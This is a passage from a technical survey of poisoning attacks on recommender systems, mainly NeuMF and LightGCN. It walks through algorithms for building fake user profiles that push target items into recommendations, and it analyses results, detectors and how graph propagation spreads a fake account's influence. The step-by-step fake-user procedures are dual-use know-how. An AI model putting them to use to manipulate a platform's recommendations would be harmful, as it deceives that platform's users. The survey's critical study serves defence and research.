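According to Huang and colleagues, existing attacks either ignored the recommender's algorithm or were designed for an older one. They call their work the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on deep-learning recommenders. Five months earlier, however, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2020) had presented an attack on neural collaborative filtering in *Towards Poisoning the Neural Collaborative Filtering-Based Recommender Systems*, and they also called their study the first.

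UNAttack, by Chen and colleagues, had already worked against neural collaborative filtering. But attacks designed for neural models were still lacking, because the methods used against older models do not transfer easily.

PGA's formula for the effect of a fake rating works only because an item's embedding solves a linear equation if everything else stays fixed. NeuMF computes its scores through several layers whose weights also change during training, so there is no comparable equation.

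Attackers of image classifiers don't need such a formula because they can follow the gradient back to the input and make a pixel slightly brighter or darker. But NeuMF's input is only a user ID and an item ID, which can't be changed by small amounts. The attacker can instead treat the fake user's clicks as adjustable values between 0 and 1, but this brings back the two-level problem, in which every change to the fake data requires a new training run.

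Huang and colleagues expect that this approach could take thousands of rounds for each fake user. An attack size of 5% on MovieLens 1M, a larger dataset with 6,040 users, means 302 fake users. At a thousand rounds each, the attacker would have to train NeuMF 302,000 times. NeuMF's scores also vary between training runs on the same data, which can hide the effect of a small change in the clicks.

### The poison model

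Huang and colleagues first train a copy of the recommender, which they call the *poison model*, to recommend the target item. They then work out which items a fake user would have clicked in such a model.

To train it, they need a smooth stand-in for the hit ratio. For a genuine user *u* who has not rated the target item *t*, the loss is

$$\ell_u = \max\Big\{\min_{i\in L_u}\log\hat{y}_{ui}-\log\hat{y}_{ut},\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

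L is the user's recommendation list, and the minimum selects its lowest-scoring item, which the target has to outscore. If that item scores 0.20 and the target 0.05, the loss is log 4, or 1.39. The loss is 0 when the two scores are equal. The constant κ adds a safety margin. With the default of 1, the loss keeps falling until the target scores about 2.7 times as much as the other item, which is 0.54 in this example.

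The 2018 attack on random walks used a loss that almost ignored users for whom the target was far from the list. The logarithm in the 2021 attack's loss removes this difference. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − *ŷ* as the target's raw score, before σ is applied, increases. This rate is 0.95 for a user whose target score is 0.05 and 0.999 for one whose target score is 0.001, so training the poison model gives about equal weight to users who are far from being recommended the target and users who are closer.

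The full loss for the poison model adds the attacker's aim to ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\Big(\lVert\hat{\mathbf{y}}_v\rVert^2+\eta\sum_u\ell_u\Big)$$

The first term is NeuMF's usual training loss. It keeps the poison model accurate, since a platform would be unlikely to deploy a model that predicted clicks poorly. The vector **ŷ** holds the model's predicted scores for the fake user *v*, and the squared term keeps them small. The original two-level problem used the fake user's actual ratings instead of **ŷ**. Predicted scores depend directly on the model's weights, so ordinary training can reduce the whole loss without requiring the attacker to differentiate through a training run. With the default settings (λ = 0.01 and η = 100), the users' losses have a weight of 1.

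The attack creates fake users one at a time:

1. Add a fake user who has rated only the target item.
2. Train a new copy of NeuMF in the usual way on the genuine data and all fake data so far.
3. Continue the training with the poison loss, so that the copy moves towards recommending the target.
4. Take the copy's predicted scores for the fake user and multiply each item's score by a discount, which starts at 1 for every item.
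5. Choose the items with the highest discounted scores as filler items, 30 by default.
6. Lower the discounts of those items and return to step 1.

On datasets with star ratings, the attack also draws a rating for each filler item from a distribution fitted to the genuine ratings.

Step 5 relies on training raising a user's predicted scores for the items they have clicked. Items with high predicted scores are therefore likely to be ones the user clicked, so Huang and colleagues use high predicted scores to choose the fake user's clicks. This is a reasonable guess, but a recommender trained on these 30 clicks is not guaranteed to end up close to the poison model.

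Huang and colleagues call the discount in step 4 a "selection probability", although it involves no chance. Each use of an item multiplies its discount by 0.9 on MovieLens 100K and by 0.3 on data from the music site Last.fm. After three uses, an item keeps 73% of its score on MovieLens 100K and under 3% on Last.fm. The discount prevents the fake users from all choosing the same items, which would tie the target to only a small part of the catalogue. The attack worked less well on MovieLens 100K without the discount.

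The method requires only one round of ordinary training and one of poison training for each fake user. This was still so slow on MovieLens 1M that Huang and colleagues generated five fake users at a time. Newer attacks also spend time on retraining. For example, the algorithm that Xie and colleagues published in 2026 retrains its surrogate model before every update of the fake data.

### Results on three datasets

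The main tests assume an attacker who knows the training data, NeuMF's architecture and its settings. Huang and colleagues compared their attack with the random attack, the bandwagon attack and PGA, each with 30 filler items per fake user. They trained NeuMF 30 times for each result and took the average. With 5% fake users, HR@10 came out as follows:

| Dataset and target items | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | PGA | Huang and colleagues |
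|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, random | 0.0025 | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0090 | 0.0151 |
| MovieLens 100K, unpopular | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 0.0206 |
| MovieLens 1M, random | 0.0017 | 0.0069 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 |
| MovieLens 1M, unpopular | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 | 0.0060 |
| Last.fm, random | 0.0024 | 0.0216 | 0.0176 | 0.0210 | 0.0243 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 0.0003 | 0.0118 | 0.0094 | 0.0118 | 0.0161 |

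The new attack's clearest success is with unpopular films on MovieLens 100K, where its hit ratio is six times PGA's. The target film reaches about 19 of the 943 genuine users instead of three, but the attack needs 47 fake users to do this.

Each list has ten places and the catalogue has 1,682 films, so an average film appears on about 0.6% of lists. The attack takes a film that was on no lists and puts it on 2.1% of them, more than three times the average. It even lifts unpopular films higher than random ones. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because an attack also lifts items related to the target, which then compete with it, and unpopular items have fewer related items.

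On MovieLens 1M, the lead is much smaller. For random targets, the new attack reaches about 60 people with 302 fake users, compared with about 48 for the bandwagon attack. These figures are averages over only five target items. PGA does worse here than choosing filler items at random.

On Last.fm, the new attack's lead over the random attack for random targets is only two people, 17 against 15 out of 701. The average hit ratios differ by 0.0027, far less than the standard deviations across the ten target items, which are 0.0109 for the new attack and 0.0098 for the random attack. The discount may explain why the attack gains so little. The 35 fake users make 1,050 filler choices, and no artist appeared more than twice in the example Huang and colleagues examined. The filler items must therefore include at least 525 of the 1,594 artists, which is not very different from picking them at random.

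Small attacks had little effect with any method. On MovieLens 100K, adding 0.5% fake users (five accounts) raised the hit ratio for random targets from 0.0025 to 0.0034 with the new attack and to 0.0032 with PGA.

Huang and colleagues attribute PGA's poor results to NeuMF's non-linear network, since PGA's design assumes a dot product. A simpler explanation is that they convert every rating in the MovieLens data to a 1 before training NeuMF. PGA chooses films at random and optimises only their star ratings, so the conversion removes everything it optimised. PGA should then do about as well as the random attack, and it does, except for a modest lead on MovieLens 100K. The new attack optimises the choice of films, which the conversion doesn't change.

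A further test on MovieLens 100K supports that choice. In the main tests, every fake user rates the target item. Huang and colleagues dropped this rule and let each attack select all of a fake user's items by its own method. The three older attacks then had no effect, but the new one still raised the hit ratio for random targets from 0.0025 to 0.0064 with 5% fake users. Some of this increase may occur because the poison model has learned to score the target highly, so the attack can select the target without the rule.

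### Less knowledge, a different network and a detector

The attack was nearly as effective when the attacker could see only 30% of the ratings in MovieLens 1M. Its hit ratio for random targets fell from 0.0099 to 0.0092, and it was 0.0091 when the attacker could see all the ratings of 30% of the users. The random attack stayed at 0.0069, while PGA fell to 0.0040 in the first case and 0.0035 in the second.

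The same test suggests how noisy the results are. With 30% of the ratings, the bandwagon attack fell from 0.0080 to 0.0060, below the random attack. Only three of its 30 filler items depend on knowing which films rate highly, and the other 27 are random. Worse information about three films seems unlikely to cause such a large drop, so a good part of it is probably chance. The drop is about as large as the new attack's lead over the bandwagon attack with full data.

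To test transfer, Huang and colleagues designed fake users on one version of NeuMF and added them to another with a different number of network layers. They call this a grey-box setting because the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data but not the exact architecture. On MovieLens 100K, the attack with 5% fake users did almost as well for random targets as in the earlier test (0.0150 against 0.0151). For unpopular targets its score fell from 0.0206 to 0.0141, which was still four times that of the best older attack. On Last.fm the results depended on the attack size, and with 1% fake users and random targets the new attack did slightly worse than all three older ones.

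This is an easy test of transfer because both versions have the same dot-product branch, the same training loss and the same kind of data. A platform that the attacker cannot inspect might differ in all three. The result applies to an attacker who has correctly guessed that the platform uses NeuMF but has one detail wrong.

The detector in the last set of tests uses statistics of each user's star ratings, much like the detector in the 2018 tests on random walks. A second step looks for items with suspiciously many top ratings and clears flagged users who have not given such an item the top rating. Huang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, using 300 of its fake users and 300 genuine ones. On MovieLens 100K with 5% fake users, these were the results for random targets:

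| Attack | Fake users missed | Genuine users flagged | HR@10 without detector | HR@10 with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.0078 | 0.0020 |
| Bandwagon | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.0081 | 0.0019 |
| PGA | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.0090 | 0.0031 |
| Huang and colleagues | 23.4% | 12.9% | 0.0151 | 0.0067 |

The detector nearly eliminates the effect of the older attacks and cuts the new attack's hit ratio by more than half. It flags 36 of the 47 fake users, but also about 122 genuine ones. With the detector and 1% fake users, all four attacks have a hit ratio of 0.0029, barely above the ratio without an attack, so the new attack no longer has an advantage.

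The attack's fake users are probably harder to detect because of their filler items. Several of the detector's statistics give extra weight to rarely rated films, which are common among random filler items. The attack instead chooses filler items using a model's predicted scores, which tend to favour films that many people have rated. The detector also depends on star ratings, which NeuMF ignores. Last.fm has no star ratings, so the detector's statistics would always be zero there.

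### The missing comparison

A stronger rival already existed in the influence-function attack that Fang and colleagues fitted to matrix factorisation in 2020, which concentrates on the most influential genuine users. To find them, it estimates how the prediction for user *o* and target *t* would change if user *k* had never rated item *j*:

$$\Delta\hat{r}_{ot}\approx\frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla\hat{r}_{ot}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{kj}$$

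E is the set of all ratings. The rightmost factor, ∇ℓ, is the gradient of the loss on the one rating with respect to the model's embeddings, and the matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around its minimum. The inverse of H converts the gradient into the shift in the embeddings that removing the rating would cause. The remaining factor converts this shift into a change in the predicted rating. For each user, the attack adds up the sizes of these changes over all of the user's ratings and all predictions for the target, and it keeps the 400 users with the largest totals.

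Fang and colleagues compared this with versions that optimised for 400 random users or for all users. On Amazon Digital Music, a dataset of 8,844 users, HR@10 for random targets was:

| Attack size | PGA | 400 random users | All users | 400 influential users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.0107 | 0.0141 | 0.0498 | 0.0543 |
| 0.5% | 0.0945 | 0.0942 | 0.1355 | 0.1521 |
| 1% | 0.1803 | 0.2054 | 0.2492 | 0.2567 |
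| 5% | 0.5702 | 0.5653 | 0.5832 | 0.6021 |

At 0.3%, or about 27 fake users, the attack reaches five times as many people as PGA. By 5% the lead is almost gone, as happened with the 2018 attack on random walks. The influence function contributes rather little, since most of the lead over PGA remains when the attack uses all users instead of only influential ones. On Yelp data at 0.5%, the version with all users was slightly better (0.2304 against 0.2262). The larger gain seems to come from targeting recommendation lists instead of predicted ratings.

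Huang and colleagues could have applied this attack the way they applied PGA, by designing the fake users on matrix factorisation and adding them to NeuMF's training data. They say they could not apply it directly because they would first have to derive the influence function for neural collaborative filtering. Refitting the attack to NeuMF would require that derivation, but they did not refit PGA either. The version for all users does not need an influence function at any stage.

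The omission matters because this attack optimises its choice of filler items and assigns the ratings afterwards. Converting stars to clicks would therefore preserve the optimised choice of items, as it does for the new attack. UNAttack also chooses its filler items by optimisation, and Huang and colleagues cite it but don't test it. Their comparison shows that choosing filler items with a poison model works better than choosing them more or less at random, but it doesn't show whether an attacker gains anything by designing for NeuMF rather than designing carefully for an older algorithm.

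Attacks tend to work better on sparse data, so the much higher hit ratios on Amazon Digital Music don't mean that NeuMF is harder to attack than matrix factorisation. The average item in that dataset has fewer than six ratings, compared with 59 on MovieLens 100K and 23 on Last.fm. Huang and colleagues removed every Last.fm user and artist with fewer than ten ratings.

### How much the neural network matters

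Doubts about NeuMF itself also bear on the attack. He and colleagues had reported that NeuMF was on average 4.9% better than matrix factorisation trained with BPR. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, a 2020 paper by four Google researchers, repeated the comparison with the same data and evaluation code but a carefully tuned dot product. The measure, confusingly, is also called HR@10, but here it is the share of users for whom the model ranks an item they really did choose among the top ten of 101 candidates:

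| Model | MovieLens 1M | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.4535 | 0.2740 |
| NeuMF | 0.7093 | 0.8777 |
| Tuned dot product | 0.7294 | 0.8895 |

The gap between the last two rows is small, and *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* acknowledges that better tuning might improve NeuMF too. In the original 2017 figures, NeuMF beat the tuned dot product at only one setting, even though those figures came from the training round that did best on the test data. On this evidence, the network branch offers no advantage over a well-tuned dot product.

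A large enough network can in theory imitate a dot product, but it has trouble learning to do so. The same researchers generated artificial ratings from dot products plus noise and trained networks on them. With embeddings of length 128 and 128,000 users, the network's typical prediction error was still more than 0.02 stars higher than the dot product's. For comparison, entrants in the Netflix Prize needed about a year to reduce their error by 0.01.

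The network also takes far more computation than a dot product. With embeddings of length 128 and the layer sizes that He and colleagues suggest, it needs about 106,000 multiplications to score one item, while a dot product needs 128. Fast search methods can find the items with the largest dot products without scoring the whole catalogue, and *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* reports no equivalent for networks. The paper concludes that such a network is unsuitable for choosing items from a large catalogue in real time. A platform could still use one to reorder a shortlist, but an attacker would first have to get the target item onto that shortlist. Huang and colleagues treat NeuMF as a typical deep-learning recommender, which is doubtful for large services.

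If a dot product predicts clicks as well as NeuMF does, the network branch is a less convincing explanation for why some fake users work on NeuMF and others don't. It is still a possible explanation, because two equally accurate models can be affected differently by false data. Running all the attacks on a tuned dot product trained on the same clicks would test this. If the new attack beat PGA there by as much as it does on NeuMF, the network would explain little of its success. The closest existing evidence is the MovieLens test by Chen and colleagues, in which UNAttack with 2% fake users reached the same hit ratio on both kinds of model.

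## How LightGCN spreads the influence of a fake account

The architecture's contribution to an attack's success is easier to isolate in LightGCN than in NeuMF, because LightGCN without propagation is matrix factorisation trained with the BPR loss. If the two models respond differently to the same fake users, propagation is the likely reason. Several papers argue that propagation makes a recommender easier to poison. The propagation rule is simple enough that a fake user's gain from it can be calculated by hand, and in a realistic case the direct gain is tiny.

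### The propagation rule

Each user and item in LightGCN has a starting embedding, **e**⁽⁰⁾. Training adjusts only these starting embeddings, so LightGCN has exactly as many parameters as matrix factorisation. The model then computes further layers of embeddings from the graph:

$$\mathbf{e}_u^{(k+1)}=\sum_{i\in N_u}\frac{\mathbf{e}_i^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_i|}},\qquad \mathbf{e}_i^{(k+1)}=\sum_{u\in N_i}\frac{\mathbf{e}_u^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|N_i|\,|N_u|}}$$

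*N*ᵤ is the set of items that user *u* has clicked, and *N*ᵢ is the set of users who have clicked item *i*. A node's degree is the size of its set. Its next embedding is the sum of its neighbours' current embeddings, each divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. For example, if a user with 4 clicks has clicked an item with 25 clicks, the item's embedding is divided by √(4 × 25), or 10, before being added to the user's next embedding. In the LightGCN paper, He and colleagues report that using only one of the two degrees made the model less accurate, and that training became numerically unstable without any division.

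A user's first layer contains the items they clicked, the second contains the users who clicked those items, and the third contains those users' items. With three layers, the final embedding and the score are

$$\mathbf{e}_u=\tfrac14\big(\mathbf{e}_u^{(0)}+\mathbf{e}_u^{(1)}+\mathbf{e}_u^{(2)}+\mathbf{e}_u^{(3)}\big),\qquad \hat{y}_{ui}=\mathbf{e}_u\cdot\mathbf{e}_i$$

The averaging prevents a problem called over-smoothing, in which repeated mixing makes all embeddings too similar. When He and colleagues used only the last layer, accuracy usually peaked at two layers and was worst at four. With averaging, it kept improving slowly. On data from the location-sharing site Gowalla, recall was 0.1755 with one layer, 0.1823 with three and 0.1830 with four. (Recall here is the share of a user's held-out choices that the model places in the top 20.)

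### What LightGCN dropped from NGCF

LightGCN is a stripped-down version of NGCF, which had outperformed both NeuMF and PinSage, the graph model built for Pinterest. NGCF's rule for a user is

$$\mathbf{e}_u^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\Big(W_1\mathbf{e}_u^{(k)}+\sum_{i\in N_u}\frac{W_1\mathbf{e}_i^{(k)}+W_2(\mathbf{e}_i^{(k)}\odot\mathbf{e}_u^{(k)})}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_i|}}\Big)$$

Each layer has its own W₁ and W₂, which are matrices of learned weights that recombine the numbers in an embedding. The element-by-element product makes an item's message to a user stronger when their embeddings are similar. LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones. NGCF joins the embeddings from all layers end to end instead of averaging them.

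He and colleagues removed the weight matrices and LeakyReLU from a two-layer NGCF, separately and together, and measured recall:

| Model | Gowalla | Amazon-Book |
|---|---|---|
| NGCF | 0.1547 | 0.0330 |
| without LeakyReLU | 0.1536 | 0.0336 |
| without weight matrices | 0.1686 | 0.0368 |
| without either | 0.1742 | 0.0399 |

Their explanation is that both components come from graph models whose nodes have informative features, such as the words of a scientific paper. In a recommender's graph, each node has only an ID, so there is little to transform. The simplified model also had a lower training loss throughout, which suggests that the extra components made NGCF harder to train rather than causing it to overfit. LightGCN also drops the element-by-element product and the user's own embedding from the rule. *LightGCN: Evaluated and Enhanced* (Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici, 2023) reproduced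 the original findings.

LightGCN has no weight matrices, so we can calculate how much one node contributes to another using only the graph, before any training. In NGCF, the contribution also depends on the learned weights.

### Two routes for a fake click

In matrix factorisation, a fake click acts only through training. A BPR step on a fake user's click on the target changes the embeddings of the fake user, the target and one item that the fake user has not clicked. This affects Alice, a genuine user who likes westerns, only indirectly, through the fake user's other clicks.

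In LightGCN, the click has this effect too, but it also adds an edge to the graph. Wang and colleagues, who designed NGCF, explain the use of such edges with a path of three steps. If two users have clicked the same item, and the second has also clicked an item that is new to the first, the first may like that item too. Two such paths are stronger evidence than one. The attacker only has to supply the second user. If a fake user clicks the target and a western that Alice has clicked, a path connects the target to Alice, and each further fake user with the same clicks adds another.

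The edges also affect training. To correct a score, training adjusts all the starting embeddings that contributed to it. With three layers, these include those of nodes up to three steps from the user or the item. A fake click on the target can therefore change Alice's starting embedding in a single training step, which never happens in matrix factorisation.

### A worked example

Suppose a western, item *a*, has *n* genuine raters, including Alice, and the target item *t* has none. Alice has rated *d* items, and each of *m* fake users clicks only *a* and *t*. The degrees are then *n* + *m* for the western, *m* for the target, 2 for each fake user and *d* for Alice.

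The target's starting embedding reaches Alice in three steps:

1. It enters each fake user's first layer with weight 1/√(2*m*).
2. The western's second layer adds up the first layers of all *m* fake users, each with weight 1/√(2(*n* + *m*)).
3. Alice's third layer takes in the western's second layer with weight 1/√(*d*(*n* + *m*)).

Multiplying these together gives the weight with which the target's starting embedding enters Alice's third layer:

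$$m\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2m}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n+m)}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{d(n+m)}}=\frac{\sqrt{m}}{2\sqrt{d}\,(n+m)}$$

If the western has two genuine raters and one fake one, and Alice has rated nothing else, the three factors are 0.707, 0.408 and 0.577. Their product is 1/6, which matches the formula. If the western has 100 genuine raters and Alice has rated 25 items, the weight falls to 0.00099 with one fake user and 0.0019 with four. The weight slightly less than doubles when there are four times as many fake users, because they also raise the degrees of the target and the western. The weight peaks when the western has as many fake raters as genuine ones.

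A more popular filler item connects the target to more people but gives each of them less of it. For one fake user, if every genuine rater has 25 ratings:

| Genuine raters of the filler item | Weight for each rater | Sum over all raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.00099 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.00010 | 0.100 |

The total influence hardly changes with the popularity of the item the fake account interacts with, so the attacker mainly chooses how to divide it among users. A small push to a thousand users may not put the target on anyone's list, while a push a hundred times larger to ten users might put it on theirs. But if many users already have the target just below their top ten, a popular item is the better choice because it spreads the push to more of them.

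He and colleagues derive a more general formula for how much of one user's starting embedding enters another's second layer. The weight of user *v* in the embedding of user *u* is

$$c_{v\to u}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_v|}}\sum_{i\in N_u\cap N_v}\frac{1}{|N_i|}$$

The influence of a user *v* on another user grows with the number of items they share, especially unpopular ones, and shrinks the more active *v* is. He et al. regard this as sensible, since two people who both like an obscure film are more likely to have similar tastes than two who both like a blockbuster. A fake user therefore has the most influence over Alice when it shares many obscure items with her and has clicked little else.

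Longer fake profiles weaken the effect on any one group of users. If a fake user clicks *p* items instead of two, the 2 in the formula for the target's weight becomes *p*. With ten filler items of equal popularity, *p* is 11, and the target's weight for the raters of each filler item is 18% of what it would be if that item were the only filler. Summed over all ten groups of raters, however, the weight is 1.8 times as large as with a single filler item.

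These calculations resemble the random walk that Fang and colleagues attacked in 2018. That attack targeted a recommender based on personalised PageRank, and Xiangnan He and colleagues show that LightGCN, with suitable layer weights, can reproduce APPNP, a graph model also based on personalised PageRank. But the 2018 recommender ranked items directly by their share of the walk's visits, whereas LightGCN's weights only determine how it mixes embeddings that still have to be learned in training.

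### What the example leaves out

Training is the most important omission. Before training, the starting embeddings are random, and propagation alone does very little. Suppose they have 64 numbers each, as in the LightGCN tests, and a length of 1. With one fake user, 100 genuine raters and 25 ratings by Alice, the fake connection adds about 0.0003 to her score for the target. This is less than the weight of 0.00099 because LightGCN averages the embeddings over its layers. The dot product of Alice's and the target's random starting embeddings typically adds or subtracts about 0.008, more than twenty times as much.

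Training can make the connection matter by moving the embeddings of the fake users, the western and the target closer together. It also works against the attack, because BPR treats the target as an item that genuine users have passed over. The version of MovieLens-1M that Xie and colleagues use has about 158,000 training clicks and 3,232 items. If training draws one random unclicked item for each click, it would draw the target roughly 49 times per pass through the data. An attack size of 1% supplies 60 clicks on the target. These draws and clicks are about equally frequent, so the outcome depends on how strongly each affects the embeddings, which the three-step weight doesn't measure.

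The example also assumes that the target has no genuine ratings. If it had 15, one fake user's path would carry a quarter of the weight, but the genuine ratings would also connect the target to other people. Real users share several filler items with a set of fake users, and longer paths through other people's clicks add a little more influence.

### Is LightGCN easier to poison than matrix factorisation?

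In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that neighbourhood aggregation, another name for propagation, makes graph recommenders more susceptible than traditional ones to fake users because, as in the example, it carries the target item to distant neighbours. They cite three earlier papers for this claim. Their own tests use only graph-based recommenders, five in all, so they can't show whether matrix factorisation would be less susceptible.

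The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Xie and colleagues, who ran the same attacks on LightGCN and on matrix factorisation with the BPR loss. The attack size was 1%, and a hit meant that at least one of five target items appeared in a user's top 20. The optimised attack in this table is RevAdv, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2020:

| Dataset | Victim model | No attack | Random attack | RevAdv | Relative rise with RevAdv |
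|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Matrix factorisation | 2.94% | 2.96% | 3.33% | 13% |
| MovieLens-1M | LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.16% | 4.91% | 18% |
| Gowalla | Matrix factorisation | 1.45% | 1.47% | 1.60% | 10% |
| Gowalla | LightGCN | 0.99% | 1.15% | 1.65% | 67% |
| Amazon-book | Matrix factorisation | 0.116% | 0.117% | 0.125% | 8% |
| Amazon-book | LightGCN | 0.158% | 0.159% | 0.170% | 8% |

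The comparison is reasonably fair, because Xie and colleagues designed the RevAdv fake users on a third model, matrix factorisation with a different loss. On Gowalla, the attack reached about 87 more people with LightGCN and 20 more with matrix factorisation. On Amazon-book, the two models do not differ in relative terms. The difference on MovieLens-1M is unconvincing, since the reported spread for LightGCN without an attack is 0.7 percentage points, about as much as the attack added. Propagation seems to have helped the attacker a lot on one dataset and little or not at all on the other two.

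Filler items chosen by a crude rule also had more effect on LightGCN than on matrix factorisation in the Gowalla data. When a tenth of each fake user's items were popular and the rest were random, LightGCN's hit ratio rose by a third, to 1.32%. Matrix factorisation's rose only from 1.45% to 1.49%.

Some of LightGCN's extra vulnerability may come from how close it places fake users to genuine ones. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) added fake users to MovieLens-1M, each with a genuine user's items plus one to three target items. They compared LightGCN with its zero-layer version, which is matrix factorisation, on the same poisoned data. The average distance between a fake user and the genuine user it copied was 1.98 in LightGCN and 3.09 in matrix factorisation. A check against random genuine users ruled out smaller embeddings overall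 as the explanation.

The rule accounts for this difference. A copy and its original have nearly the same neighbours, so LightGCN computes nearly the same sum for their first layers. Matrix factorisation gives the copy a separate embedding, which is only as similar to the original's as training makes it. But being close to one person does not necessarily get the target recommended, and Swarup and colleagues did not measure whether it did in this comparison.

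*On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* (2023) separates propagation from training more completely. Its attack changes the edges around a chosen user after training, and the model is never retrained, so propagation causes the entire effect. The attacker may add or remove edges, up to 60% of the number the user already has, but may not link the user directly to the target item. With full access to a two-layer LightGCN trained on Last.fm data, the attack improved the target's rank by 89% on average. For an item in 100th place, that would mean a move to about 11th. Random edits under the same limits did poorly.

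The result shows that well-chosen edges can move an item a long way by propagation alone. It doesn't show that fake users can do the same, because a fake user can't edit Alice's click history. The attacker in the worked example has to reach her through a shared item, and the degrees of the nodes in between reduce the effect.

### Random noise and coordinated clicks

*Understanding Embedding Scaling in Collaborative Filtering* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that propagation makes a recommender *more* robust, and that LightGCN resists noisy clicks, such as accidental ones, better than either matrix factorisation or NeuMF. The paper compares propagation to a low-pass filter, which lets through broad patterns and weakens details. With three layers, LightGCN fully preserves a pattern that a single propagation step leaves unchanged, keeps 47% of one that a step halves, and keeps 25% of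 one that a step removes entirely.

Their evidence is indirect. They trained the models with longer and longer embeddings and found that matrix factorisation's accuracy often fell, recovered and fell again, while LightGCN's was more likely to keep rising. They attribute the first drop to embeddings becoming long enough to memorise noisy clicks. Leaving out the clicks that matrix factorisation fitted worst reduced the problem, which supports their explanation but isn't a direct test of how LightGCN responds to added noise.

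*GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020) tests how recommenders perform as more fraudsters are added. The rating accuracy of two older graph models fluctuated less than that of the other methods. The paper attributes this to the extra information about users and items that these models use, so propagation may not be the cause.

LightGCN does worse in tests that add random clicks. In *Quaternion-Based Graph Convolution Network for Recommendation* (2021), adding 25% noisy edges to Yelp data cut LightGCN's recall from 0.0649 to 0.0568, while the paper's own graph model lost no recall. LightGCN also had the largest drop in *Position-aware Graph Transformer for Recommendation* (2024), with 10% to 30% noise on two datasets, and it was less robust than a method based on shared neighbours in *Revisiting Neighborhood-based Link Prediction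 for Collaborative Filtering* (2022). All three papers use LightGCN as a baseline to beat and mainly compare it with newer methods. They don't establish whether LightGCN tolerates random noise better than matrix factorisation does, though it may well do so.

Even if it does, LightGCN could still be easier to poison, because fake users coordinate their clicks. Random clicks pull an embedding in different directions and partly cancel out. Four embeddings of equal length at right angles add up to a vector twice as long as each one, while four identical embeddings add up to a vector four times as long. Fake users who all click the target keep adding the same embedding. When they also share filler items, their clicks resemble those of a group with a common taste, which is the kind of pattern that propagation is meant to strengthen.

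A poisoning attack concentrates its false clicks on the target items. In Gowalla, adding 10% random clicks to the 433,356 interactions would give each of the 14,007 items about three false clicks, so no item would gain much over the others. The random attack at an attack size of 1% adds only a tenth as many clicks, from 131 fake users with 33 clicks each, but all of these users click the target items, so each target gets 131 false clicks. Such an attack could leave the average user's recommendations almost as accurate as before, and the model would then appear robust in a test that measured only recall.

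Training a model to tolerate random noise only partly protects it against edges chosen by an attacker. *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* repeats its attack on SGL, a contrastive variant of LightGCN trained to tolerate randomly missing edges. In this test, the attacker designs the changes using a separately trained LightGCN. On the Last.fm data, the average improvement in the target's rank fell from 82% with ordinary LightGCN to 41% with SGL, which would still move an item from 100th place to about 59th.

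## Attacks designed for graph convolutional recommenders

From 2018, researchers showed that a few changes to a graph could mislead graph neural networks that sort nodes into classes, such as scientific papers into subjects. Those attacks need large changes to work on the graph recommender LightGCN, so several groups built new ones in 2022 and 2023. The new attacks work very well when the attacker can inspect the trained model and the platform never retrains it. Their gains are much smaller after retraining, and the evidence so far suggests that an attacker who ignores the graph may do nearly as well.

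### From classifying nodes to ranking items

In a typical node classification task, each node is a paper, its features are the words it contains, and its edges are citations. The attacker picks one paper and changes a few words or citations until the network assigns it to the wrong subject. In LightGCN, each user and item has only an ID and a starting embedding set by the platform's own training, so the attacker has no words to change and no labels to flip. Wang, Liu and Shen (2023) point out in *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering* that changing features makes attacks on classifiers considerably stronger, so being unable to change them is a substantial disadvantage for the attacker.

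The only remaining targets are the edges, and the attacker can't change most of those either. In a recommender, each edge joins a user to an item and belongs to that user's account. The attacker chooses what the fake users click, but would need a real user's password or cooperation to change that user's clicks.

Promoting an item is also harder than flipping a node's label. To flip a label, the attacker only has to push one node's score for the wrong class above its score for the right one. A recommender ranks the whole catalogue, so in a version of Gowalla with 29,858 users and 40,981 items, the target item has to outscore at least 40,931 others to enter a single user's top 50. A promotion attack has to achieve this for many users at once. Each edit can also change other items' scores, so an edit that raises the target's score can still lower its rank.

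Finally, unlike an attack on a trained classifier, a poisoning attack can't treat the model's parameters as fixed, because the platform trains on the false data, which changes them.

### Edits to one user's history

*On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* examines whether graph recommenders are as easy to fool as other graph networks. Its attack stays closest to the older literature on node classification and keeps two simplifications from it. The model is fixed, with no retraining, and the attacker may edit the chosen user's history. The attack still has to solve the ranking problem of moving an item up that user's list.

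The attack makes one edit at a time:

1. Train a LightGCN on the same data, or use the victim's own parameters if they are known.
2. For each item except the target, calculate what the user's embedding would become if a click on that item were added or, where the user has already clicked it, removed.
3. Give each possible edit a score:

$$T=\hat{y}_{ut}-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k\in B}\hat{y}_{uk}$$

4. Make the edit with the highest score and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

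B is the set of items that rank above the target *t* for user *u*. The score rises when the target gains on these items, so an edit that boosts every item equally does not raise the score.

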